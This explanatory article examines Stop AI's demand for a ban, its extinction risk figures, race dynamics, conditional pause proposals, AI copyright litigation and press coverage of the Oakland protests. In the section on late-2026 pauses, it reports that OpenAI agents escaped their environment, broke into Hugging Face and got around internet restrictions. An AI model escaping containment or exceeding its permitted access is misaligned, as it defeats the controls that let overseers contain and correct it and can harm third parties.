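The ban would cover much more than the term AGI suggests. Stop AI wants governments to destroy every "general-purpose" model, which it defines as any model at least as capable as GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the ban would remove the chatbots that people were using during the trial.

Stop AI would first outlaw any neural network trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations computers perform. Training GPT-4 took about that many. The group would then lower the cap to 10¹², because engineers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing.

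The lower number looks like a mistake, because it caps total operations but Stop AI compares it to the speed of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. Watson ran at 80 teraflops, or 80 trillion operations per second, so it would have reached the cap in an eightieth of a second. Stop AI says it wants to leave room for specialised tools, but a cap that low would rule out almost every useful neural network, including the ones that read medical scans. The group would phase those systems out slowly to keep infrastructure running, but adds that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

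Its other demands include:

- tracking computer hardware in the way governments track supplies for nuclear weapons;
- a new federal agency, whose members must not profit from AI and must believe that controlling AGI is impossible;
- a right for the workers in any profession to ban an AI tool by majority vote to protect their jobs;
- a ban on AI in mass surveillance and censorship, and on the open release of large models.

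The rule about the agency's members is bad because, if researchers did find a way to control AGI, the government's experts would have had to promise in advance not to believe it. The workers' vote has little to do with extinction, since it would also apply to harmless tools, but it gives the group something in common with the unions that rallied outside the courthouse. The list does not include a ban on military AI.

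### The risk figures

On the event page for an earlier protest at OpenAI, Stop AI gave three estimates of the chance that AGI will cause human extinction: 19% from a poll of 2,700 researchers, 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can control a superintelligence.

The 19% comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The organisers randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

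| Cause the question asked about | People who answered | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Stop AI's figure is the mean answer from 661 people, not 2,700, and it includes outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses power. A minority who gave very high answers pulled the mean up, and half of the 661 gave 10% or less.

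The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet people asked about losing control gave higher numbers. This suggests that the wording affected the answers and that the difference between 14% and 19% is unreliable.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the survey was biased towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's lead organiser, defends it fairly well. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, but the invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. That result fits poorly with *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which found that the experts least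 familiar with AI safety were also the least worried. Both surveys recorded guesses, and AI Impacts recommends treating its numbers as rough estimates.

Stop AI leaves out what the same researchers thought about speed. In the 2023 survey, about 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 38% said faster, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. Some may have changed their minds since, but it is hard to present the researchers as supporters of a ban.

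Hinton's 50% combines two statements. According to a Stop AI press release that quotes him more fully, he gave a 50% chance that AI would try to take over the world within five to twenty years, not that it would succeed. He also said he was "kind of fifty fifty" on "us surviving this", which is closer to what the event page claims. But he has also put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, so the group chose the higher of his estimates.

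The event page gives no source for Yampolskiy's 99.99%. The figure is one man's opinion and an extreme one, since only a tenth of the survey's respondents gave a chance of 25% or more to an outcome as bad as extinction. Experts can also be casual about these numbers. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who said "off the top of my head" that the chance of AI killing her by 2100 was "like 20 percent or something".

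Stop AI could have cited the 5% median without weakening its argument much. No regulator would license an airliner that had a 5% chance of crashing. But engineers can estimate an airliner's risk from tests and past flights, and nobody has comparable data for superintelligence.

### Why each company keeps racing

In July 2026, two months after the trial, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. According to The Decoder, they argued that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. This problem is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each side does what is best for itself, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

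Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 10 points. If only one races, it takes the whole market; otherwise they split it. Each developer that races adds a 10% chance of a disaster in which both would lose 20 points each. The disaster risk therefore means an average loss of 2 points for each developer if one races, and 4 if both do.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 8 |
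| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets −2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 points by racing and 5 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and −2 by holding back. A does better by racing either way, and so does B. They end up with 1 point each, although they would have had 5 each if both had held back.

This depends on how bad the disaster is. Racing always gains a developer 5 points of the market but adds 10% to the chance of disaster, so it is worthwhile only if the disaster is less bad than losing 50 points. If the disaster is worse than that, a developer should stop even if its rival carries on. Extinction is surely worse than losing the whole market five times over, so a company that really thought its own work added 10% to the chance of extinction would have no dilemma. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former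 Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky making roughly this point about the companies behind the letter: "They could just stop."

One possible answer is that stopping would not make anyone safer, because somebody else would build the same thing. This belief changes the numbers. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% as soon as anyone races, however many do, and each developer loses 30 points in a disaster, for an average loss of 6. Two developers that hold back still get 5 each. Racing alone now brings 4, racing together brings −1 each, and holding back while the other races brings −6. Each developer would now rather hold back if the other does, but will race if it expects the other to. So neither wants to break a deal, but both are afraid to hold back first.

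A verified agreement can fix both situations. In the original table, suppose that inspectors detect cheating 90% of the time and that a developer caught cheating loses 6 points, through a fine or by losing access to chips. The average penalty is 5.4 points, so racing alone brings 2.6 points instead of 8, which is worse than the 5 points for holding back. Any average penalty above 3 points would be enough. Without inspectors, a promise changes nothing, because racing in secret still brings more points than holding back. Where each developer only fears stopping first, the agreement can work without a penalty if inspectors show each side that the other has stopped.

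The real AI race has more than two competitors, some of them in other countries. That makes an agreement harder to reach and check, but the same reasoning applies.

### A permanent ban or a conditional pause

Stop the AI Race, a separate group, asks for something closer to that agreement. It wants the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to stop developing frontier models (the most capable ones) if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. Under its proposal, independent auditors would check that the labs had stopped.

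No company falls behind by signing such a promise, because it binds no one until everyone has joined. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies the same idea to employees, who would each stop advancing AI for a set number of months once enough staff at every frontier lab had signed.

But a chief executive who expects one rival to refuse can also sign and carry on as before. In *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026), Michaël Trazzi, who organises the group, said that once everyone agreed to the pause, "I think we can enforce this". Enforcement is the hard part, and judging by the payoff table, companies would probably want to see it before they stopped. Companies can also abandon their promises. The group complained that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous.

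Still, a chief executive could accept the demand. Stop the AI Race claims some progress because Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause, and Amodei said he would "figure something out" if only the two of them were in the race. Trazzi points out that these statements are not commitments. No AI company's chief executive is likely to go even that far with Stop AI, which wants the company dissolved. The demand's precise wording also won over at least one marcher. Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would not have joined a march against AI in general.

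Other campaigners take positions between those of the two groups. PauseAI (2024), in which Kirchner and Reichstadter were once involved, wants to halt the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. In the institute's poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop it until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Stop AI cites an older poll in which 63% wanted regulators to "actively prevent" superintelligence. Neither poll shows that most Americans would support destroying every model as capable as GPT-4.

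Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone could ever show that AGI is safe. If Stop AI is right that nobody could, a pause until AGI is shown to be safe would amount to a permanent ban. If research could eventually solve the problem, a permanent ban would needlessly give up AGI's benefits. A pause has the practical advantage that it can start before anyone settles this question.

### Objections and replies

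A common objection is that rivals, especially in China, would carry on. Stop AI replies that the leading companies are American, so the halt has to begin in the United States. It also cites a 2023 poll in which 67% of Americans favoured limits on powerful models even at the risk of falling behind China. The group plans to bring 3.5% of Americans into peaceful protest, a threshold it takes from a study of movements that overthrew governments. If the Chinese and Russian governments then refused to listen, it would help people in those countries resist them.

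That is closer to a hope than a plan. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American ban might give the world about an extra year.

Stop AI could make a better reply, that if nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters which country builds it. Amodei's warning that authoritarian states must not "build AI first" makes sense only if those states could then control it. But this reply does not justify the ban Stop AI has proposed, which also covers models at the level of GPT-4. Those models are controllable enough to be useful, and a country that destroyed all of its own would fall behind in ways that have nothing to do with superintelligence.

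Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, offers a more careful answer on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. A permanent ban gives up the option to resume and some of the bargaining power that comes with it.

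Verification is a problem for every version of the idea. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts favour a deal like nuclear arms control, with checks on both sides. Stop AI's plan to track hardware makes sense for training runs of around 10²⁵ operations, which need large numbers of specialised chips that inspectors could find and count. It would not work at 10¹², because an ordinary laptop can do that many operations in seconds. Stop AI admits that even a sensible cap would have to come down as training became more efficient. Each reduction would make cheating easier to hide. Inspectors also could not find every copy of the models that people have already downloaded.

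Another objection to stopping AI is the benefits it could bring. Amodei entered the field because he thought AI would speed up the search for treatments for disease, and he also expects it to advance science and reduce poverty. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman go further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", although they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Stop AI answers that a cure for cancer is no use to an extinct species. That is a good argument against rushing, since a delay only postpones the cure. The benefits are a much stronger objection to a permanent ban, because people would lose them forever, and the group's case for a ban then depends entirely on its claim that AGI can never be made safe.

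Stop AI's argument is weakest where it demands proof that AI will stay safe forever. Nobody can prove that about any technology, and requiring it would rule out aircraft and power stations. Regulators in those industries instead ask for a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptably low.

But the AI companies do not meet this lower standard either. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), saying he believed that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to responsibly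 continue at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI to do what its developers intend.

Stop AI would do better to drop the word "forever" and ask why AI companies are allowed to build something potentially more dangerous than a nuclear reactor with less evidence that it is safe. That argument would justify making the companies wait, but not a permanent ban.

### The pauses of late 2026

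The companies slowed down a little after the trial. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models, then released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

Later that month an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

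These incidents support Stop AI's case more than any of its percentages do. Within a few months, OpenAI, a leading company, twice failed to contain systems far weaker than a superintelligence, but it noticed and was able to stop the work. The protesters fear a system that would prevent this, and nothing that happened in 2026 settles whether one is coming.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, without an incident to prompt it, had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wrote that Anthropic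 was also moving many researchers from making models more capable to making them safer.

The AI Futures Project was less impressed. It estimates from its model that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, so the next training run can start with better methods.

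Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's steps, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop more capable ones. If the company kept this up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates come from a model of future events, so the comparison between the two steps is more useful than the exact delays.

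A company that slows down alone for a few days is acting consistently with the prisoner's dilemma, because it loses little and the payoff table only predicts that companies will not give up much while their rivals continue. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were each taking precautions but "neither is stopping", and that the industry had settled on the milder word "pacing". Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

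Governments have made less progress than the companies. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the move, and he wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety without loosening its export controls. A hotline would help each government learn of an accident in the other's country, but it would not limit what either side can train or give inspectors access to data centres.

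## Why did they protest the use of artists' work?

AI companies train their models on paintings, photographs, books and articles, mostly without asking or paying the people who made them. The organisers of the noon protests objected to this as well as to the AI race. But no known signs, speeches or photographs from Oakland show anyone on the plaza making this complaint, and it is unclear which organisers wanted it included.

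The best account of what demonstrators said is in the Associated Press article *Lawyers for Elon Musk and OpenAI make their final case* (2026), from Thursday 14 May, one of the dates set for a noon protest. More than a dozen people accused both sides of harming the environment, jobs and mental health, and said the AI industry would wipe out humanity. One sign read "Stop replacing healthcare workers with chatboxes!" Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a peace activist from Berkeley, called for a global ban on AI. The reporters quoted nobody speaking for artists.

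The closest link to copyright is a Bloomberg photograph from the same day of Suchir Balaji's parents at a news conference outside the court, though nothing ties them to Stop AI. NBC News Clone, a site that rewrites NBC's stories, reproduced it in *'Billionaires versus billionaires'*. Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in October 2024 that he believed the company had broken copyright law. He was found dead the next month. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide. His parents dispute that ruling and may have come to talk about it instead of copyright.

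### What artists object to

Thousands of artists explained the complaint more fully in an October 2024 statement against the unlicensed use of creative works to train AI. The signatories, who included Kazuo Ishiguro and all five members of Radiohead, called this use "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works" (The Art Newspaper, 2024).

Kelly McKernan, an illustrator suing several makers of image generators, told Fortune (2023), "Someone's profiting from my work. I had rent due yesterday, and I'm $200 short."

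A placard about stolen art can stand for three complaints, and each can be true without the others:

- Consent: a company copied the work without asking. An artist may object to this even if the company pays, and even if nobody ever uses the model.
- Payment: the company earned money with the help of the work and shared none of it. A fee would settle this.
- Competition: customers now get pictures from the model instead of hiring an artist. This would hurt an illustrator even if the company had licensed every picture it used.

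Adobe, for example, trained its Firefly image generator largely on pictures from its own licensed stock library. That partly addresses the first two complaints, but a publisher that makes a book cover with Firefly still does not hire an illustrator.

### How a picture gets into a model

Training an image generator starts with copying pictures. The developers of Stable Diffusion, one of the first popular image generators, used a dataset from LAION, a German nonprofit. LAION had gathered links to 5.85 billion pictures, along with the text that appeared beside them. The dataset didn't contain the pictures themselves, so anyone who wanted to train on it had to download a copy of each one.

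Next comes training. The software adds random noise to a picture and asks the model to work out what the noise was, using the caption as a clue. For each point in the picture, the calculation is:

noisy value = √a × original value + √(1 − a) × noise

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower *a* means more noise. Suppose a point has a value of 0.5, the noise is 1.0 and *a* is 0.64. The model receives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0. If it predicts that the noise was 0.7, the error is 0.3, and the score for that point is the error squared, 0.09. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the roughly one billion numbers that determine its predictions, to make the error slightly smaller next time. (Stable Diffusion does the same with a compressed version of the picture.) After billions of adjustments, the parameters reflect what pictures with particular captions tend to look like.

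To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and, guided by a user's request, gradually removes the noise it predicts. If many captions in the training data included an illustrator's name, a user can type that name and get a picture in that illustrator's style.

The model cannot contain a copy of everything it learned from. The first Stable Diffusion was a file of about four gigabytes trained on around two billion pictures, which leaves two bytes for each, enough to store two letters of text. It can still memorise some pictures, especially ones that appear many times in the data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), chose 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures and generated 500 images from each one's caption. They recovered about 100 near-copies, which is very few but enough to disprove the claim that these models never store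 pictures.

Chatbots learn in a similar way, by predicting the next piece of a text instead of the noise in a picture, and they can also repeat text they were trained on. OpenAI's own expert witness found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) on PayAuthors, a site that tracks copyright cases against AI companies. At that rate, about one in 830,000, a billion chats would produce 1,200 verbatim outputs.

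A chatbot can also use an article that was never in its training data by looking it up when a user asks a question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) explains that news publishers are suing over this too.

The imitation of style upsets many artists, but copyright covers it less than any other part of the process. Copyright protects particular drawings, not styles, so human artists may freely imitate each other's styles, and image-generator companies rely on this. EVOX, which licenses car photographs, is suing several of these companies over about 104,000 of its pictures. Three of the defendants replied in October 2026 that the outputs copied only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). If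 that is true, it is a good defence of the outputs, but it does not excuse the initial copying.

### Fair use and one illustrator

The companies' main defence for that copying is fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider four factors together, and the company has to show that, on balance, they favour fair use.

Imagine an illustrator who makes her living from book covers and has put 200 drawings on her website. A company downloads them all and uses them, with her name in the captions, to train an image generator that it sells by subscription.

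1. **The purpose and character of the use.** A use is "transformative" if it has a new purpose or character. The company would say that it copied the drawings to learn patterns, not to show them to anyone. The illustrator would say that it sells a machine for making illustrations, which is her own business. She could cite the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, which Warhol based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The court held that licensing the portrait to a magazine served much the same purpose as the photograph, so this factor favoured Goldsmith.
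2. **The nature of the work.** Drawings are creative, and the law protects them more strongly than factual works. This helps the illustrator, but judges rarely give it much weight.
3. **The amount used.** The company copied every drawing in full. That counts against it unless it needed whole drawings for a legitimate purpose, and a model cannot learn much about composition from the corner of a picture.
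4. **The effect on the market.** The illustrator could lose sales because the generator produces near-copies of her drawings, lose the fee she might have charged for training, or lose commissions because the market fills up with cheap pictures that resemble nobody's work in particular.

The fourth fair use factor, market harm, is the hardest to judge. Near-copies clearly count as harm, but they are rare. Counting lost training fees as harm is circular, because the company owes a fee only if the use was not fair, which is what the court is trying to decide.

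The lost commissions probably worry her most. Lawyers call this kind of harm market dilution. Suppose she used to get 20 covers a year at $800 each and now gets 12. She has lost $6,400 a year, but it is hard to blame this on the copying of her drawings, because a model trained on two billion pictures would make nearly the same covers without her 200. Her argument is stronger when customers type in her name, since the model could not imitate her without being trained on her work.

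### Rulings in California

Two judges in the Northern District of California, where Musk's case was also tried, ruled on AI training in the same week of June 2025. Both cases were about books.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued the maker of the Claude chatbot. On 23 June Judge William Alsup held that training on their books was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent library, which Alsup held was not fair use. He ordered a trial on the pirated copies.

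Anthropic settled before the trial for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books before lawyers' fees. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval on 25 September 2025. Anthropic paid for having pirated the books, not for training on them. Under Alsup's ruling, it could have trained on the same books for the price of one copy of each. The settlement also covered only books on an agreed list, so an illustrator with drawings on a website got nothing.

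On 25 June Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by 13 authors over its Llama models. He held that Meta's training was fair use on the evidence before him, but thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases. He wrote that market dilution could have been a winning argument, but that the authors had hardly made it and had offered no meaningful evidence for it. The ruling applied only to those 13 authors, and it left open a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

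The judges agreed that training was transformative and that authors could not count lost training fees as harm, but they disagreed about competition. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce a flood of competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a schoolchild cannot produce countless books in almost no time. His view is stronger, since artists are complaining about the size and speed of the competition. But the authors in his case still lost for lack of evidence, and an illustrator would need to show more than one year of low income.

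Neither ruling binds a judge in New York, and neither involved pictures.

### The artists' own case

The leading case about pictures is Andersen v. Stability AI. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the artists McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed it on 13 January 2023 on behalf of themselves and other artists. Their lawyers wrote on a website that they wanted AI to be "fair & ethical for everyone" (quoted in Center for Art Law, 2024). Supporters of image generators put up a rival site comparing artists who fight the technology to "whittlers mad at power tools".

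Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims in October 2023. After the artists rewrote them, he let the main copyright claims go ahead in August 2024, without deciding whether the training was fair use. The case continues against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. In September 2026 Orrick postponed the next big hearing for the second time that year, to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). At that hearing, more than four and a half years after the artists sued, he is due to consider whether the three can represent other artists and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. He has not set a trial date.

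Others have sued over different parts of the process. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal accuse Midjourney of intentionally promoting infringement. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that they were still fighting its attempt to narrow the case. A 3D artist from Los Angeles accused Meta of stripping copyright information from art used for training. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that the judge dismissed the suit but let the artist try again. Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics. According to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, the judge in that case called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output in dispute.

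### The case against OpenAI in New York

The next major ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In April 2025 his court took over a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including ones from the Authors Guild and the New York Times. In September 2026 both sides asked him to rule on fair use without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers say the companies infringed 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Paying for all of them at Anthropic's rate of $3,000 a work would cost $32.4 billion.

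OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from the works without reproducing them. The publishers reply that the companies copied without a licence to build products that compete with the originals. On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from people and groups outside the case. Harfield (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, had counted 52 a few days earlier and found that most supported the owners. Some of the 52 came from artists and creative unions. OpenAI quoted 20 that supported its side, including one from the US government. The number of briefs on each side does not decide a case, but the government's support could matter more than most.

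Matthew Sag, a law professor, supports the AI companies in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026). He argues that a court should judge whether training is transformative by what the models produce in realistic use. If they almost never reproduce a work, then in his view the copying done to train them has not replaced it. He considers market dilution a speculative harm to creators as a group, and argues that copyright is a poor way to deal with it because copyright gives each owner rights in particular works.

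The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that training is not transformative, and that even if it were, that would not settle whether it is fair use. It relies heavily on the Warhol decision. It also distinguishes AI training from Google Books, which a New York appeals court held to be fair use in 2015. Google had scanned millions of books so that people could search them and see short snippets. Such a search engine helps readers find a book, while a chatbot or image generator can give them a substitute.

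Sag's point about dilution is legally sound. The illustrator in the example lost work because of two billion pictures, not her 200, and a lawsuit over her 200 can hardly fix that. But it does not follow that the harm is small or that nobody should address it. It may be a matter for Congress, which could tax AI companies or fund artists without deciding who copied what.

The two sides also disagree about licences. The Alliance says a healthy market in licences for AI training already exists, so copying without a licence costs owners money. Sag replies that companies sometimes pay for access or to avoid a lawsuit, which does not prove that a wider market exists. Sag also says that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible.

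Licensing pictures on this scale is possible. Radio stations play millions of songs without negotiating with each songwriter, because they pay collecting societies that share out the money. The difficulty is the price. A developer that paid $3,000 for each of two billion pictures would owe $6 trillion. At $1 each it would owe $2 billion, which a large company could afford, but the illustrator would get $200 for her 200 pictures, less than she charges for one cover. Mass licensing could give artists a say in how companies use their work, but it would not replace their income.

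### Licences or a ban

Many artists would let AI companies use their work under a licence. The 2024 statement opposed "unlicensed" use. More than 700 artists, including Scarlett Johansson and R.E.M., later joined "Stealing isn't Innovation", a campaign that asks AI companies for licences and partnerships, according to Engadget's *A-List creatives sign up to fight AI*.

Stop AI cannot accept a deal that pays artists for training data, because an AI that can wipe out humanity is just as dangerous if its developer has paid for the data. Matthew Hall, then the group's interim leader, told KALW (2025) that it wanted "a permanent global ban on the development of artificial super intelligence". Protesters made both demands in the same plaza, but that ban would not help illustrators, since image generators are not superintelligent and companies could go on selling them.

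The group's written proposal goes much further than Hall's summary and would affect artists in stages. Its first limit on training, 10²⁵ operations, would still allow many image generators. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion reported using 150,000 hours on chips that perform roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice. That is about 5 × 10²² operations, or roughly 1/200 of the limit. ChatGPT's image maker would probably not be allowed, because it is part of a general-purpose model. The final limit would rule out the remaining image generators too.

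| Change | Copying without consent | Lack of payment | Competition from AI pictures | Danger from superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licences | Solved | Solved | Remains | Remains |
| Payment after the fact, as in Bartz | Remains | Partly solved | Remains | Remains |
| Ban on superintelligence only | Remains | Remains | Remains | Solved, if the ban holds |
| Stop AI's final limit on training | Mostly solved for future works | Remains for past use | Mostly solved | Solved, if the ban holds |

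The proposed right of workers to vote out an AI tool seems to suit artists better than the ban does, because it addresses competition from AI, which neither a licence nor a fair-use ruling would do. But it is hard to see how it would work for illustrators, most of whom are freelancers with no common employer and no list of eligible voters. Publishers and small businesses that want cheap pictures would have no say.

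Licences could turn some artists against a ban, because an artist who gets a yearly payment from an AI company has a reason to want the company to survive. Licensing costs could also hurt small developers more than rich ones, leaving AI development to the companies that Stop AI most wants to close.

The two causes overlap most in what a court could order. In its 2023 complaint, the New York Times asked for the destruction of any GPT models and training sets that contained its work. If Stein found the training illegal and granted this request, OpenAI would have to destroy some of the models that Stop AI wants destroyed. But OpenAI could then train new models on licensed or out-of-copyright works.

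## Did the protests reach anyone or change anything?

The noon protests probably reached few people beyond the plaza and are not known to have led to any later event. More anti-AI protests followed that summer and autumn, and in November four nonprofits asked a court to freeze the development of new AI models. Of the groups behind these efforts, only QuitGPT, an anti-AI organisation, is known to have protested outside the Oakland courthouse.

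### What news readers learned

Ten accounts of the trial are known to mention or show the protesters. The fullest is by Rocket Drew, who spent the first week in court for the technology news site The Information.

| Account | What readers learned about the protesters |
|---|---|
| KTVU, 27 April | They rallied while the court chose a jury |
| Associated Press photograph, 27 April | They gave interviews; no group named |
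| The Information, first week | Four groups came, including Stop AI; one protester's opinion; the text of a flyer |
| The Guardian | They had red "STOP AI" banners |
| ABC7, 4 May | There were fewer of them than the week before |
| Associated Press, 14 May | More than a dozen came; their complaints, one sign and a call for a global ban on AI |
| Thairath Online, 14 May | Labour, climate and technology activists objected to AI's effects on work, health care and the environment |
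| Law360, after the verdict | They were peaceful, chanted and waved signs |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, after the verdict | They were a regular presence |
| Snappr News photographs, 18 May | Stop AI protesters spoke to the press |

The name Stop AI appeared in three of the ten articles, and in the Guardian's it was on a banner. None of the ten is known to quote a member of the group. The demand closest to Stop AI's was in the Associated Press article of 14 May, in which Phoebe Thomas Sorgen called for a global ban, but the article introduced her as a peace activist. The complaint about artists' work is not known to have appeared anywhere.

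This count includes only reports that mentioned the protesters, so it overstates their prominence and can't show what share of the coverage they got. It also leaves out television footage and social media, where a red banner behind a lawyer might have reached more people than any of these articles.

Drew reported that dozens of protesters came on the first day, from Stop AI, QuitGPT, Tesla Takedown and Purge Palantir. The last two campaign against Musk's car company and the data-analysis company Palantir. The only protester he quoted, a Bay Area teacher, said she hoped Musk would get "everything he's asking for", although she also insulted Musk. She and a friend then handed Drew a flyer that read "Whoever wins, we lose". This would have confused anyone trying to work out what the protesters wanted. Drew put the protesters last in his list of nine highlights.

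Other coverage suggests that the protesters were competing for attention with the drama of the trial itself. In its summary of an episode about the trial, KQED's podcast *Close All Tabs* promised backstabbing, secret diary entries and pleading text messages, and did not mention protesters. Its reading list included a Wired article about the "fancy butt cushions" people were using at the trial and a Verge article headlined "Musk v. Altman proved that AI is led by the wrong people". Many of the protesters would have agreed with that headline, but a journalist could reach the same conclusion from the testimony without speaking to any of them.

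### Why the crowd of reporters did not help much

Reporters had come to Oakland to cover Musk and Altman. Those with seats in the courtroom were inside at noon, and anyone who left to interview protesters risked missing testimony. The television crews outside had more time, but their editors also wanted news of the trial.

The organisers also started late. The Information reported that the number of protesters had already dwindled by the afternoon of 30 April, the day Musk finished testifying, and the first noon protest was not due until five days later. KTVU had put the protesters in its headline on the opening day, when they were new, but a protest repeated twice a week soon stops being news unless it grows or something happens at it.

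Banners and signs are also easier to report than arguments. A journalist can describe a red banner in half a sentence, but Stop AI's case for a ban takes several steps, and the complaint about artists requires explaining how companies train their models. Reporters would have had to fit both into stories about a charity dispute, so it isn't surprising that the Associated Press printed a sign about "chatboxes" instead.

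Stop AI's main warning, the danger of extinction, got some attention, but mostly because of Musk, who owned one of the companies the group wanted to close. He testified that "the biggest risk is that AI kills us all", and The Information began its headline with the judge's ban on discussing extinction, which it called the "Doom Ban". Readers were more likely to hear the warning from Musk's side than from Stop AI.

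On 20 October, about two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, perhaps no more than were on the Oakland plaza on 14 May. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) was devoted to the rally and included the organisers' names, their demands and photographs of the speakers, whereas the protesters at the trial had to share coverage with two billionaires. The comparison isn't perfect, because the rally was part of a national walkout and AI safety had become bigger news since May. But it suggests that Stop AI might have got more from one well-publicised protest of its own than from eight lunchtime protests outside the trial.

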